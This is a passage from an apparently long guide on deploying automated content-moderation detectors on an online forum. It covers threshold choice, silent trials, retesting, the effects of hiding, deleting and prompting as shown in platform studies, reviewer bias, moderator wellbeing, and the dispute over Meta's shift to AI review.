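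Their comparison between models has a clearer lesson for choosing a threshold, which is that models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra had an F1 score of 0.80 on all three dialects together, and AraBERT, a much smaller model trained on the labelled comments, scored 0.77. Wrongful flags made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors but only about half of the trained models' errors. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about women's dress that the native speakers didn't consider sexist, while the trained models missed more sexism that contained no open insults.

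Rewriting a detector's instructions can seem to fix wrongful flags against a group while mostly making the detector more lenient. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems on 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs, labeled by members of the communities that reclaimed them. The systems agreed least with these labels on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where agreement was near or below chance for almost every system.

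Instructing Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs raised its F1 score for recognising them from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores fell for hostile uses as well as reclaimed ones, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. After such a change, a forum should check whether the detector misses more attacks.

Comparisons between groups also need enough harmless comments for each group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) audited a TikTok video classifier that wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless clips with no identifiable language and four of 46 in English. That gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. A forum would need roughly 430 harmless comments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful-flag rates of 5% and 10%. The forum can sort comments by language or by the group they mention, so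 it doesn't have to guess who wrote them.

### A silent trial

Before flags have any effect, the forum should run the detector on live comments for a few weeks and only record what it would have flagged. Wikipedia's editors already have tools that work this way. *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on Wikipedia's edit filters, quotes guidance on testing new filters with a setting that only logs matching edits. A plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers organise their work, describes Automoderator, a tool that can be set to undo suspect edits or only log them.

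Moderators should work as usual during the trial, without seeing the flags. If they can see the flags, they will probably check the flagged comments first, and the forum won't learn what they would have found by themselves. The exception is flags for threats of violence or suicide, which should go to a moderator from the first day.

The software should record each comment's score, the time, the rule involved, the number of views before and after scoring, and any later action by moderators. With the scores saved, the forum can work out which comments the detector would have flagged at any threshold, without rerunning the trial. It can also see how many flags arrive on the busiest day, which matters more to a volunteer team than the average, and how many harmful comments the detector would have caught before most people read them.

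A silent trial can't show how members will react once flags have consequences. Some may reword their insults, and others may stop posting after a wrongful removal, so it makes sense to start with a high threshold and lower it gradually. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Define Automoderator's default configuration for small wikis* proposes a cautious starting threshold of 0.985, to be adjusted once people have seen how the tool behaves. Another forum shouldn't copy that number, because a score of 0.985 from a different detector could mean something else.

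### When to test again

A detector's precision can change with the share of comments that are harmful, even if the software stays the same. If the share of harmful comments on the parenting forum falls from 1% to 0.5%, precision at the high threshold drops from 55% to 38%. If outsiders raid the forum and the share rises to 3%, precision climbs to 79%. In both cases, the detector still catches 60% of harmful comments and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

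Such shifts may happen in practice. Park and colleagues estimate that norm violations fell from 6.39% of comments in popular Reddit communities in 2016–17 to 4.44% in December 2020. The uncertainty ranges overlap, though, so some or all of the fall could be due to chance.

Detectors can also perform worse on new topics. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the first version of Meta's Llama Guard caught 92% of the hateful posts from Gab but only 59% of those in a COVID-19 dataset. Perspective caught at least 96% of both, so a new topic may greatly affect one detector and barely affect another. Performance doesn't always change quickly over time. *Lost in Moderation* repeated its main tests a few months later and got consistent results.

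A small monthly check is a reasonable compromise. If moderators label 200 randomly chosen flags and precision is around 55%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. They would notice a fall to 40%, but couldn't be confident that a fall to 50% was real.

Moderators should also label some comments that scored just below the threshold, because checking only flagged comments doesn't show which harmful ones the detector has started to miss. In the worked example, 300 random comments scoring between the two thresholds would include about 19 harmful ones. If moderators later find 40 in a sample of the same size, either the forum has become more hostile or the detector is missing more.

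Some changes call for a full retest straight away:

- The provider releases a new version of the detector, or the forum changes its settings or instructions.
- The forum changes a rule and relabels the affected comments.
- Many new members arrive who use a different language or dialect.
- Members start reporting a kind of comment that the tool hardly ever flags.

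## Choosing what a flag sets off

A flag changes nothing for members until a person or a program acts on it, and different actions help different people. On the parenting forum, hiding "People like you shouldn't have children" as soon as it appears protects the parent and everyone else who would have read it. But its author doesn't find out and may write another reply like it. Removing the reply and warning its author could prevent that, but if the removal comes an hour later, the parent has probably already read the reply.

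### Queueing a comment for a moderator

The most cautious option is to leave a flagged comment visible and queue it for review. Someone whose comment is wrongly flagged never notices, but a correct flag helps only people who arrive after the review, and the member under attack is rarely one of them.

A forum can instead hold posts until a moderator approves them. Facebook's Post Approvals feature lets group moderators do this for every post. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports that the feature reduced low-quality posts but led moderators of very active groups to set up round-the-clock shifts.

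Holding only flagged comments takes much less work. At the high threshold from the worked example, the parenting forum would hold about 110 comments a day, roughly 50 of them harmless. Those 50 would be delayed too, so a parent who asks about a baby's fever at 2 a.m. might get no answer until morning. Holding comments therefore makes sense only if moderators are usually around, or if the harm is serious enough to justify the delay.

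### Two trials of hiding on Nextdoor

Software can hide a comment without waiting for a moderator. The largest trials of this took place on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods where members join with their real names and home addresses. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 100,000 members each. In both, a filter hid offensive content from half of the members, and the other half saw everything. The filter didn't notify authors when it hid their content.

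| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2022 | November 2023 |
| Members | US | English-language members in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia |
| What the filter hid | Comments that a member had reported as hurtful or harmful and that a model expected moderators to remove | Posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score of 0.70 or more |
| Period compared | 30 days before and after joining the trial | 60 days before and after joining the trial |
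| Offensive comments viewed per member | 2.35 without the filter, 2.07 with it (12% fewer) | 0.237 without the filter, 0.071 with it (70% fewer) |
| Offensive posts viewed per member | The filter didn't cover posts | 0.085 without the filter, 0.004 with it (95% fewer) |
| Visits per member | 25.0 without the filter, 25.3 with it | 12.2 without the filter, 12.0 with it |

The first filter achieved little because it acted only after a comment was reported, and by then many people had already read it. For the slowest 2% of comments, the delay was more than a week. The second filter scored everything almost as soon as it was posted, and also suppressed notifications about hidden posts.

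Grüning and Katsaros compared how each group's behaviour changed after the filter started, which matters because the groups already differed. In the second trial, members with the filter wrote fewer comments than the others (0.35 each compared with 0.47), but the gap had been about the same before the trial.

In the first trial, the filter had no significant effect on any of the 11 other measures. These included how much members viewed posts, comments and advertisements, how much they wrote and reacted, and how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. Visits rose slightly in both groups, by about the same amount.

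Of the second trial's 13 other measures, only the average toxicity of the comments members viewed changed significantly. It fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it. With 13 tests, a difference that small could be due to chance, and the measure reflects what the filter showed members rather than what they did.

### How much the Nextdoor result rules out

The evidence on visits is strong, and the published figures imply that neither filter changed their number by more than about 3%. This is some reassurance for forum operators who worry that hiding abuse will drive members away.

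It's much less clear that hiding offensive content has no other effect, because most members saw hardly any of it. Grüning and Katsaros examined 40,000 people in the second trial and found that in the month before it began, 93% had seen no offensive posts or comments and 69% hadn't opened Nextdoor at all. The filter had almost nothing to hide from these people, so it could hardly have changed their behaviour.

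Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out the most obvious explanation for the first result, that the filter was too weak. The second filter was far stronger in percentage terms, but it spared the average member only about 0.25 offensive posts and comments over 60 days, compared with 0.28 comments over 30 days for the first. (This treats the averages as totals for the whole period. One appendix calls them daily, but that would mean 12 visits a day, which is implausible for a group that had mostly stayed away the month before.) The trials also defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but the second filter doesn't seem to have made a bigger difference to what a typical member saw.

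Members who had seen offensive content before the second trial showed no change in visits, viewing or posting. There were only about 2,800 of them, so the analysis could have missed modest effects.

A Bayesian analysis adds very little to the evidence for the null result, though it appears to support it. The analysis produces a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two explanations, here "the filter had an effect" and "it had none". Most measures had a Bayes factor of around 0.1, which means the data fitted "no effect" about ten times better.

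However, the researchers ran this analysis on random samples of 1,000 people to keep the computation manageable. In the second trial, the filter cut views of offensive comments by 70%, yet the Bayes factor for those views was also about 0.1. For offensive posts, where the cut was 95%, it was 1.5, which barely favours an effect. Because the analysis missed a 70% reduction, it can't show that other behaviour stayed the same.

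The evidence that members kept writing offensive content is also weak. Each group wrote only about 600 offensive comments in the first trial and about 100 in the second. These counts were so small, and varied so much between members, that either trial could easily have missed a fall of a quarter.

Neither trial measured well-being or what members thought of their neighbours, which is the most important limitation for a community that wants to reduce experienced harm. Someone who opens Nextdoor to find a plumber will probably come back even if a neighbour was rude last time, but they may still have a better evening if they never see the insult.

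### Deleting with a warning on Facebook

An earlier study, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), compared hiding comments with deleting them. It analysed 412 million comments that US adults wrote on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid a comment unless the reader chose to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Authors who had recently broken the rules also could not post for a day.

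The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write worse comments probably behave differently anyway. With a deletion threshold of 0.90, for example, a comment that scores 0.901 is hardly any worse than one that scores 0.899, but Facebook is much more likely to delete it. If people whose comments scored just above the threshold then behave better than those whose comments scored just below it, deletion is the likely reason.

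The real threshold was "fuzzy", meaning that Facebook deleted some comments below it, for example after members reported them, and left up some above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. If that chance rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and people whose comments score just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those just below, then a deletion prevents an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 violations.

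The study also found an effect of 0.12 for first-time offenders in the week after a deletion. Similar commenters just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted that week, so deletion cut later violations by about half. First-time offenders also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, there was still a clear fall in violations but no longer a clear fall in commenting, so these people seem to have kept commenting while breaking fewer rules.

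Deleting a comment also reduced later violations by other people in the conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, a deletion prevented 0.95 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 in similar threads. Excluding the original author's comments, it prevented 0.88. Deletion would therefore spare members some later violations as well as the deleted comment, although the study found no clear effect in longer threads.

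Hiding had no significant effect on authors or on threads. The researchers had more data on hiding than on deletion, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as deletion's.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the warning told authors their comment had broken a rule, whereas authors who didn't know Facebook had hidden a comment had no reason to write the next one differently. Grüning and Katsaros favour this explanation. Facebook normally hid comments that scored just below the deletion threshold, so the study compared deletion with hiding. Few readers would have seen the comment in either case, so reduced visibility is unlikely to explain the difference. The one-day suspension can't explain the whole effect either, because first-time offenders received only a warning.

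But nobody in these studies randomly assigned the notice. The effect of hiding was measured at a lower score, on milder comments whose authors may have been less likely to offend again. The classifier counted only the violations it detected, so some of the improvement could come from people learning to word their threats more carefully. A forum could test the explanation by hiding flagged comments and notifying a random half of their authors.

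Platforms may not always be free to hide content silently. Grüning and Katsaros note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when they remove or demote content.

### What authors do after a removal

If notice matters, its sender and wording might matter too. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million Reddit removal messages from 2021 to 2025 and compared those from bots, from moderators' personal accounts and from "modteam" accounts, which a whole team shares.

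Zhou and colleagues estimated how likely each user was to withdraw (post far less than before), resist (have an unusually large share of later posts removed) or comply (do neither). Users were most likely to comply after a message from a bot and most likely to withdraw after one from a modteam account. The average probability of withdrawing was 0.085 higher after a modteam message than after a bot's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgement, while an anonymous team gives people nobody to argue with.

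The comparison has a serious weakness because bots and modteam accounts did different work. About 55% of bot messages concerned account problems, such as a new account or too little karma (Reddit's reputation score). Only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% of messages from modteam accounts. Someone whose account was too new only has to wait to count as having complied.

The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation and was largest for harmful content. But bots probably handled the more obvious cases, and an observational study can't separate the effect of who sent the message from the effect of the case itself. This evidence alone doesn't justify replacing moderators' messages with a bot's.

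Withdrawal isn't always bad for members. It was most common after removals for harmful or illegal content, and a forum may be better off if someone who threatens people posts less. But it's a loss if the person made one clumsy remark or did nothing wrong.

The results on wording are more useful, though they are also only correlations. For harmful content, longer messages tended to meet more resistance, perhaps because moderators write more to people who are already difficult. For formatting mistakes, messages that explained the reasoning tended to meet less. A notice about an attack could be two sentences that name the rule and say how to appeal. A notice about a missing title should explain how to add one.

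### Asking authors to think again

A prompt appears before anyone has read the comment, so if it works, it spares the target as well as other readers. Twitter tested prompts that asked people to reconsider before posting a tweet its software had flagged as offensive. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), people cancelled the tweet 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time, but only 37% of the revisions were less offensive. So about 17% of prompts stopped or softened a tweet.

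The effect extended beyond the flagged tweet. People who received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets overall, and the proportion of offensive replies to the tweets that triggered a prompt also fell by 6%. These improvements are small, but prompts take no moderator time, and a wrongly flagged author loses only a few seconds because they can post anyway. Prompts are therefore a good use for flags that are too unreliable to justify hiding posts.

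Reddit's Post Guidance lets each community's moderators set patterns that the software checks while someone drafts a post. A match can display a message the moderators wrote, block the post until the author changes it, or both. r/AskReddit, for example, can require every title to end with a question mark.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, some of whom worked for Reddit, tested Post Guidance in 2023 on 97,616 people who started drafting a post in one of 33 communities. They switched it on for a randomly chosen half and followed each person for 28 days.

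| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but slightly more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer of their contributions, and other members reported their posts 9% less often. Their posts also got 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes, though they may have drawn some of that attention away from posts by people without the feature. People with the feature didn't visit or vote more often.

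The people who benefited most were those who wanted to follow the rules and would otherwise have had a post removed over a detail. Moderators also had less to review. Whether readers benefited is harder to judge, because many of the rules concerned format or topic, and a text pattern can't enforce a rule like "be kind." Reports fell, which is encouraging, but members report posts for many reasons besides being hurt.

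Post Guidance may also have taught some people how to get around the rules. Removals by human moderators didn't fall, and among people who submitted at least one post, they were about 18% higher with Post Guidance. That comparison is imperfect because the feature also affected who submitted a post. Still, people who are shown which word triggered a rule can easily respell it, so the parenting forum's prompt could read, "This may read as an attack on another parent," without highlighting a word.

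The experiment covered only posts written on Reddit's desktop site, so prompts on phones, or for quick replies in an argument, could work differently.

### Blocking people in advance

A tool can also act against accounts. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues describe Twitter blocklists in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*. A blocklist is a list of accounts that the software blocks before they can interact with a subscriber. A bot can do something similar for a whole community. This stops even an account's first comment, but if an account is listed by mistake, all its harmless comments are blocked too.

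Blocking likely harassers can have side effects. Nguyen, Rai and Maruping (2024), in *Understanding the Unintended Effects of Human-Machine Moderation in Addressing Harassment*, studied Reddit communities that used blocklist bots alongside human moderators. They scored 4 million comments for harassment and used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the bots. They found evidence that the communities' membership declined and that harassment increased in neighbouring communities on the same topic.

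They also predicted that harassment from within would increase, because members who no longer met their opponents would come to see themselves as a group under siege and feel freer to attack outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by identifying who was harassed before and after the bot arrived.

The harassment scores came from Detoxify, so some of the measured increase could be harmless swearing. Some could also come from conflicts that were already growing, since that is when communities tend to adopt a blocklist. But the spillover is a good reason to look beyond one community's own numbers. If the parenting forum blocks a group of hostile users and they move to a sister forum for single parents, the first forum's figures improve while some of the same parents are harassed on the second.

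### Letting members decide for themselves

Members of the same forum can want different posts hidden. A parent who has just lost a baby may want to avoid birth announcements, which other members wouldn't want the forum to remove. A personal filter can hide these posts for that parent alone.

In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 24 social media users to try four kinds of filter on a simulated feed: a list of blocked words, an on-off switch for toxic content and two kinds of slider. Many participants resisted strict settings because they feared missing something relevant or wanted to hear what other people had to say. They also found labels unclear, and some thought that platforms and lawmakers should share the work of protecting people.

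In a survey of 983 US adults that Jhaver and colleagues cite, 52.4% preferred a personal setting to the platform's default for handling hate speech. But people may not use the settings they say they prefer. In the first Nextdoor trial, members used the switch to show all comments in under 1% of the cases where it appeared, so the default determined what nearly all of them saw. They may have been content with the filter or may not have noticed the switch.

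A personal filter is poor protection against an attack on a particular person. If a parent filters out the reply "People like you shouldn't have children," everyone else can still read it, agree with it and repeat it. The filter reduces the parent's distress but doesn't protect their standing in the group. Attacks therefore have to be covered by platform-wide or community-wide rules, while personal filters can cover subjects that hurt some members and help others.

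Another way to give members a choice is to let the person who started a discussion manage its replies. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 content creators to imagine that about 10 of 100 comments on a post subtly belittled their identity, and to rate three responses on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Delete | Reply | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 3.66 | 4.65 |
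| Public image | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Promotion by the platform's algorithm | 4.05 | 4.58 | 4.23 |
| Effort required | 3.21 | 4.70 | 3.43 |

Creators thought deletion was the safest response for them and replying was less safe than doing nothing. They also thought the algorithm would promote them most if they replied. Expected safety and public image predicted which response they would choose, but expected promotion didn't.

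The creators answered questions about an imagined situation and might act differently when facing a real insult. They also have an audience to impress, unlike most people who ask a forum for help. Still, the ratings are a reason to doubt the common advice to answer hateful comments with better arguments, at least when that advice is given to the target. Other members or a moderator can reply instead.

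On the parenting forum, the tool could hide a flagged reply from the person who asked the question and offer to show it. That person could then ask for its removal or leave the decision to a moderator. They wouldn't have to read an insult to get it removed, whereas the creators in the survey would have had to. They shouldn't be able to delete any reply they like, though, or people will remove polite disagreement.

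### Matching the action to the harm

These actions work better together. The Nextdoor trials show that fast hiding can prevent most exposure, and the Facebook study suggests that a warning improves the author's later behavior. For a serious attack, a forum can hide the comment at once, have a moderator check it, and then either restore it or remove it with a notice.

How much the tool should do by itself depends on the precision the forum has measured for each rule, which might be 95% for slurs but only 55% for personal attacks.

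None of these studies compared all the actions across different kinds of harm, so the table below relies partly on judgement.

| Kind of harm | If flags are nearly always right | If flags are often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence against a member | Hide at once and alert a moderator, who removes it with notice and considers a ban | Hide at once and put it at the top of the queue |
| Slur or open insult aimed at a member | Remove automatically, with a short notice and a way to appeal | Prompt the author; if they post it anyway, leave it visible and queue it |
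| Polite contempt or disguised hostility | Hold for a moderator who can see the thread and the author's history | Leave visible and queue it |
| Subject that distresses some members and helps others | Leave visible, and let members filter it for themselves | Leave visible, and let authors add a content label that filters can use |
| Member who may be in danger, such as someone who mentions suicide | Leave visible unless it endangers others, and alert a moderator at once | The same, because a needless check costs little |
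| Organised harassment from outside | Block the accounts for a limited time, and warn neighbouring communities | Hold comments from new accounts until a moderator has checked them |
| Wrong format or missing information | Block the post until the author fixes it, and explain how | Show a prompt that the author can dismiss |

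## Reviewing flags and correcting the wrong ones

Many of these actions rely on a moderator to decide whether the tool was right to flag a comment. The flag affects which comments the moderator reads, and it may also affect the decision, because the moderator starts reading expecting something to be wrong.

The tool is meant to direct moderators' attention. Nobody on the parenting forum can read 10,000 comments a day, but one person can read the 110 flagged at the high threshold. The flags can also affect moderators' judgement, which is riskier. About 50 of those 110 comments are harmless, and moderators who judge nine in ten of them correctly will wrongly remove five. If the flags make moderators trust the tool too much and they clear only seven in ten, they will wrongly remove 15.

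Even without flags, moderators who are short of time often judge a contribution by who wrote it, and are warier of people with new accounts or empty profiles. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) call the resulting bias "overprofiling", meaning that moderators scrutinise people who look suspicious and overlook others who behave just as badly. Flags could reinforce this habit or draw attention to bad behaviour by people moderators normally trust.

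### Coloured flags on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers revert bad edits, which restores the earlier version of the page. A feature called RCFilters helps them by putting coloured dots beside recent edits. A model scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging, and three thresholds determine whether the edit gets a yellow dot ("maybe damaging"), an orange one ("likely damaging") or a red one ("very likely damaging"). Volunteers can also see whether an edit's author has an account and a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

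TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied RCFilters on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They used the same design as the Facebook deletion study, so a jump in reverts at a threshold is probably due to the flag. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The percentages below are estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Editors | Threshold | Share reverted just below it | Share reverted just above it |
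|---|---|---|---|
| All | Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| All | Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| All | Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |
| Without an account | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| With an account | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Without an account | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| With an account | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| With an account but no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
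| With an account and a user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

A "maybe damaging" flag roughly tripled an edit's chance of being reverted, compared with nearly identical unflagged edits.

The flags also reduced the bias against people without accounts. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, volunteers reverted these people's edits more than twice as often as those of registered editors. Just above it, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to less than six.

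But the gap narrowed because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered people, not because they treated people without accounts more leniently. That is an improvement only if the extra reverts were deserved, so the researchers also counted how often a third person undid a revert. For editors without accounts, the share of reverts that were undone fell slightly, from 3.1% to 2.8% with a "likely damaging" flag and from 3.3% to 2.9% with a "very likely damaging" flag. So the flags don't seem to have caused many more bad reverts. The measure is weak, however, because somebody has to notice a bad revert before they can undo it, and that person may have seen the same flag and trusted it.

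By contrast, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without user pages from under two points to almost 11. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, flags also raised the odds of a revert more for people without accounts than for registered editors, but this result is less reliable because bots on some editions act on the same threshold.

The model itself was also biased against people without accounts and overestimated how often their edits were damaging. So if two edits had the same score, the one from a person without an account was probably better. Even reverting edits with the same score at equal rates would have been somewhat unfair to people without accounts.

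The study is good evidence that a flag can counteract moderators' prejudices as well as add to them, depending on which prejudice you measure. It's less useful for predicting what would happen on a forum, where the problem is cruelty rather than vandalism and moderators sometimes need to know an author's history.

It also can't separate the flags' effect on which edits volunteers opened from their effect on how volunteers judged them, because volunteers may never have opened many of the unflagged edits. A forum could separate the two by adding some unflagged comments to the review queue and hiding the flags on a random half of the flagged ones. If moderators removed 60% of the flagged comments when they could see the flag and 50% when they couldn't, seeing the flag would account for the difference of ten percentage points. A colleague who hadn't seen the flags could then check whether the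 extra removals were right.

### Softening what moderators have to read

People who review flags read abuse for hours, and research has linked this work to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In some experiments, blurring images or turning them grey made reviewing them less distressing without reducing reviewers' accuracy. It is harder to make text less distressing because the distress comes from its meaning.

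*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that covers the name of the group a comment attacks, so that "women" becomes a grey box, and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. Moderators can click to see the original words.

The researchers asked 80 people to moderate 100 comments for an imaginary news site. One group saw the original comments, another saw them with the targets covered, a third with the offensive phrases reworded, and a fourth used the full tool. People who saw altered comments rated the hatred as less severe, but they weren't in a better mood or less tired afterward than people who read the originals. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, and recall was slightly higher in the two groups that saw reworded phrases.

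In interviews, participants were much more positive. They said the tool was a buffer that gave them time to prepare, and that it helped keep hateful opinions from seeming normal.

I would not conclude from the null result that softening text is useless.

With about 20 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 SD. It also used volunteers playing a role for a single task, whereas moderators' distress builds up over months. Still, a forum shouldn't expect such a tool to solve the problem. The lower severity ratings are a reason for caution, so a moderator deciding between a warning and a ban should read the original comment first. Covering the target can also hide what makes a comment an attack, or what makes it harmless when its author belongs to the group it mentions.

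### Losing a post

Suppose the parenting forum's tool hides the question "My sister called me an unfit mother. What do I say to her?" and doesn't notify its author. She can still see her question, but nobody answers it. She may well conclude that the other parents agree with her sister. She can't appeal because she doesn't know the tool hid her question.

In *How Do Users Experience Moderation?*, Ma, You and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies of people whose content or accounts had been moderated, published between 2016 and early 2022. Platforms often gave no detailed reason for a decision, so people had to work out for themselves what they had done wrong. Some complained that the platform hadn't told them which policy they had broken. Many found appeals hard to use. People's reactions to moderation tended to start with an immediate emotion, followed by a changed view of the platform and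 then a change in behaviour.

Reddit users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. In an experiment with Facebook users, explanations written by either a person or an algorithm made decisions seem less unfair. A small forum can therefore automate its explanations and still keep some of their benefit.

The people in these studies included gender and sexual minorities, people who earn money from their videos, and members of eating-disorder communities who felt that removals had taken away support and a chance to recover. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* adds drug harm-reduction accounts, some with large followings, which platforms have banned or moderated without clear explanations. Wrongful removal can therefore affect people who badly need a community, but researchers chose whom to study, so we can't tell from these studies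 which groups lose the most posts. The review also covers people whose posts did break the rules, and they can feel just as wronged.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues summarise research which found that newcomers were less likely to continue after a sanction, especially if nobody explained it clearly, and that frequent reverts may help explain falling participation on Wikipedia. Newcomers are also the most likely to break a rule by accident, so a forum that removes their first post without explanation may lose members who would have been happy to fix it.

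*Women's Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces* cites research in which systems that detect and delete content left people unsupported against subtle insults that broke no policy, while the moderation itself felt punitive. On the parenting forum, a mother might report snide replies and see no action taken, then have her angry answer to them deleted within seconds.

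### Posts about racism

Asking a person to check each flag won't help much if people make the same mistake as the software. Researchers studied real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform and found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had suffered. Human users also disproportionately marked these posts for removal.

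Many forums treat a flag and a member's report as separate evidence, and act faster when a comment has both. But when a post is about racism, the flag and the report may reflect the same bias. A rule that automatically hides any comment with a high score from the tool and three reports would then pose the greatest risk to the members it is meant to protect.

In a follow-up experiment, just witnessing this kind of suppression also gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and of their place in it. A forum that counts only members whose posts were wrongly removed will therefore underestimate the harm.

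As a remedy, the researchers developed new wording for community guidelines. The parenting forum could add a similar sentence to its rule: "Members may describe racism they have experienced, including what someone said to them, even if it is upsetting to read." Moderators and a language model can both apply that sentence, but a general toxicity classifier would be unaffected by it. The forum should test the new wording on real examples and check that it doesn't let through abuse from people who merely say they are describing an experience.

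### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

The biggest current dispute about wrongful removals concerns Meta. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over several years and rely less on outside contractors. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the company plans to have language models handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

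Employees told the *Guardian* in November that the change had been a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Some teams have shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams before learning that they no longer existed.

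Meta disputes this. It says its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations in its latest tests, and that people can still appeal.

Meta's published figures don't suggest that the accuracy of its removals fell sharply overall as AI took over a large part of the reviewing. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. The share of removals that were wrong therefore stayed about level on Facebook and may have fallen by more than a third on Instagram.

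Meta and its employees could both be right, because a worldwide average can improve while some users are treated much worse. Suppose precision was 90% in every language before the change. If it then rose to 93% in languages that account for 80% of removals and fell to 83% in the rest, the average would rise to 91%. In the second group of languages, wrongful removals would rise from 10% to 17% of all removals.

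The 13% figure is also hard to interpret, because Meta's statement doesn't define "mistake." If the figure is a reduction in the share of removals that are wrong, it would lower a human error rate of 10% to 8.7%. But if the AI systems also removed 1,200 posts for every 1,000 that humans had removed, wrongful removals would rise from 100 to 104.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts of the change. Meta wants to justify replacing people, and the employees who speak to reporters may be the unhappiest or the most worried about their jobs, but they also see individual cases that averages don't show. Smaller markets also had problems before 2026. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes slow or inadequate answers to appeals as a long-standing failure, so a fair comparison needs figures from before the change.

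To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish:

- wrongful removals and missed violations for AI and human reviewers on comparable posts, by language and type of content
- the number of posts that each removed or hid, since employees also complain about harmless content that stays up but loses its audience
- the number of appeals in each language, how long people waited, and how often Meta reversed its decision
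- the same figures for 2025

Native speakers would need to label the posts without knowing who had made the original decision. The models learned partly from past human decisions, so they could otherwise score well by repeating reviewers' mistakes. Detecting a fall in wrongful removals from 10% to 8.7% would take about 7,900 removals from each kind of reviewer in each language, which is a lot of work for a forum but very little for Meta.

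Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company already labels samples in multiple languages, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, but Meta reports only the global result. Its measurements may also become less independent, because the company has begun using AI to help measure how much violating content people see, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, may be able to help. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board welcomes several possible benefits of language models, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warns about bias, sarcasm and coded language. It has called for independent oversight and performance data. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so outsiders will still need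 the performance data.

### A procedure for correcting mistakes

A forum needs a way to correct its mistakes however good its tool is. Here is what the parenting forum might send to the author of the hidden question:

> We've hidden your question about what your sister said. Our software flagged it as breaking the rule against attacking other members. If you were quoting someone, that's allowed. If you reply to this message, a moderator will look at your question by tomorrow evening.

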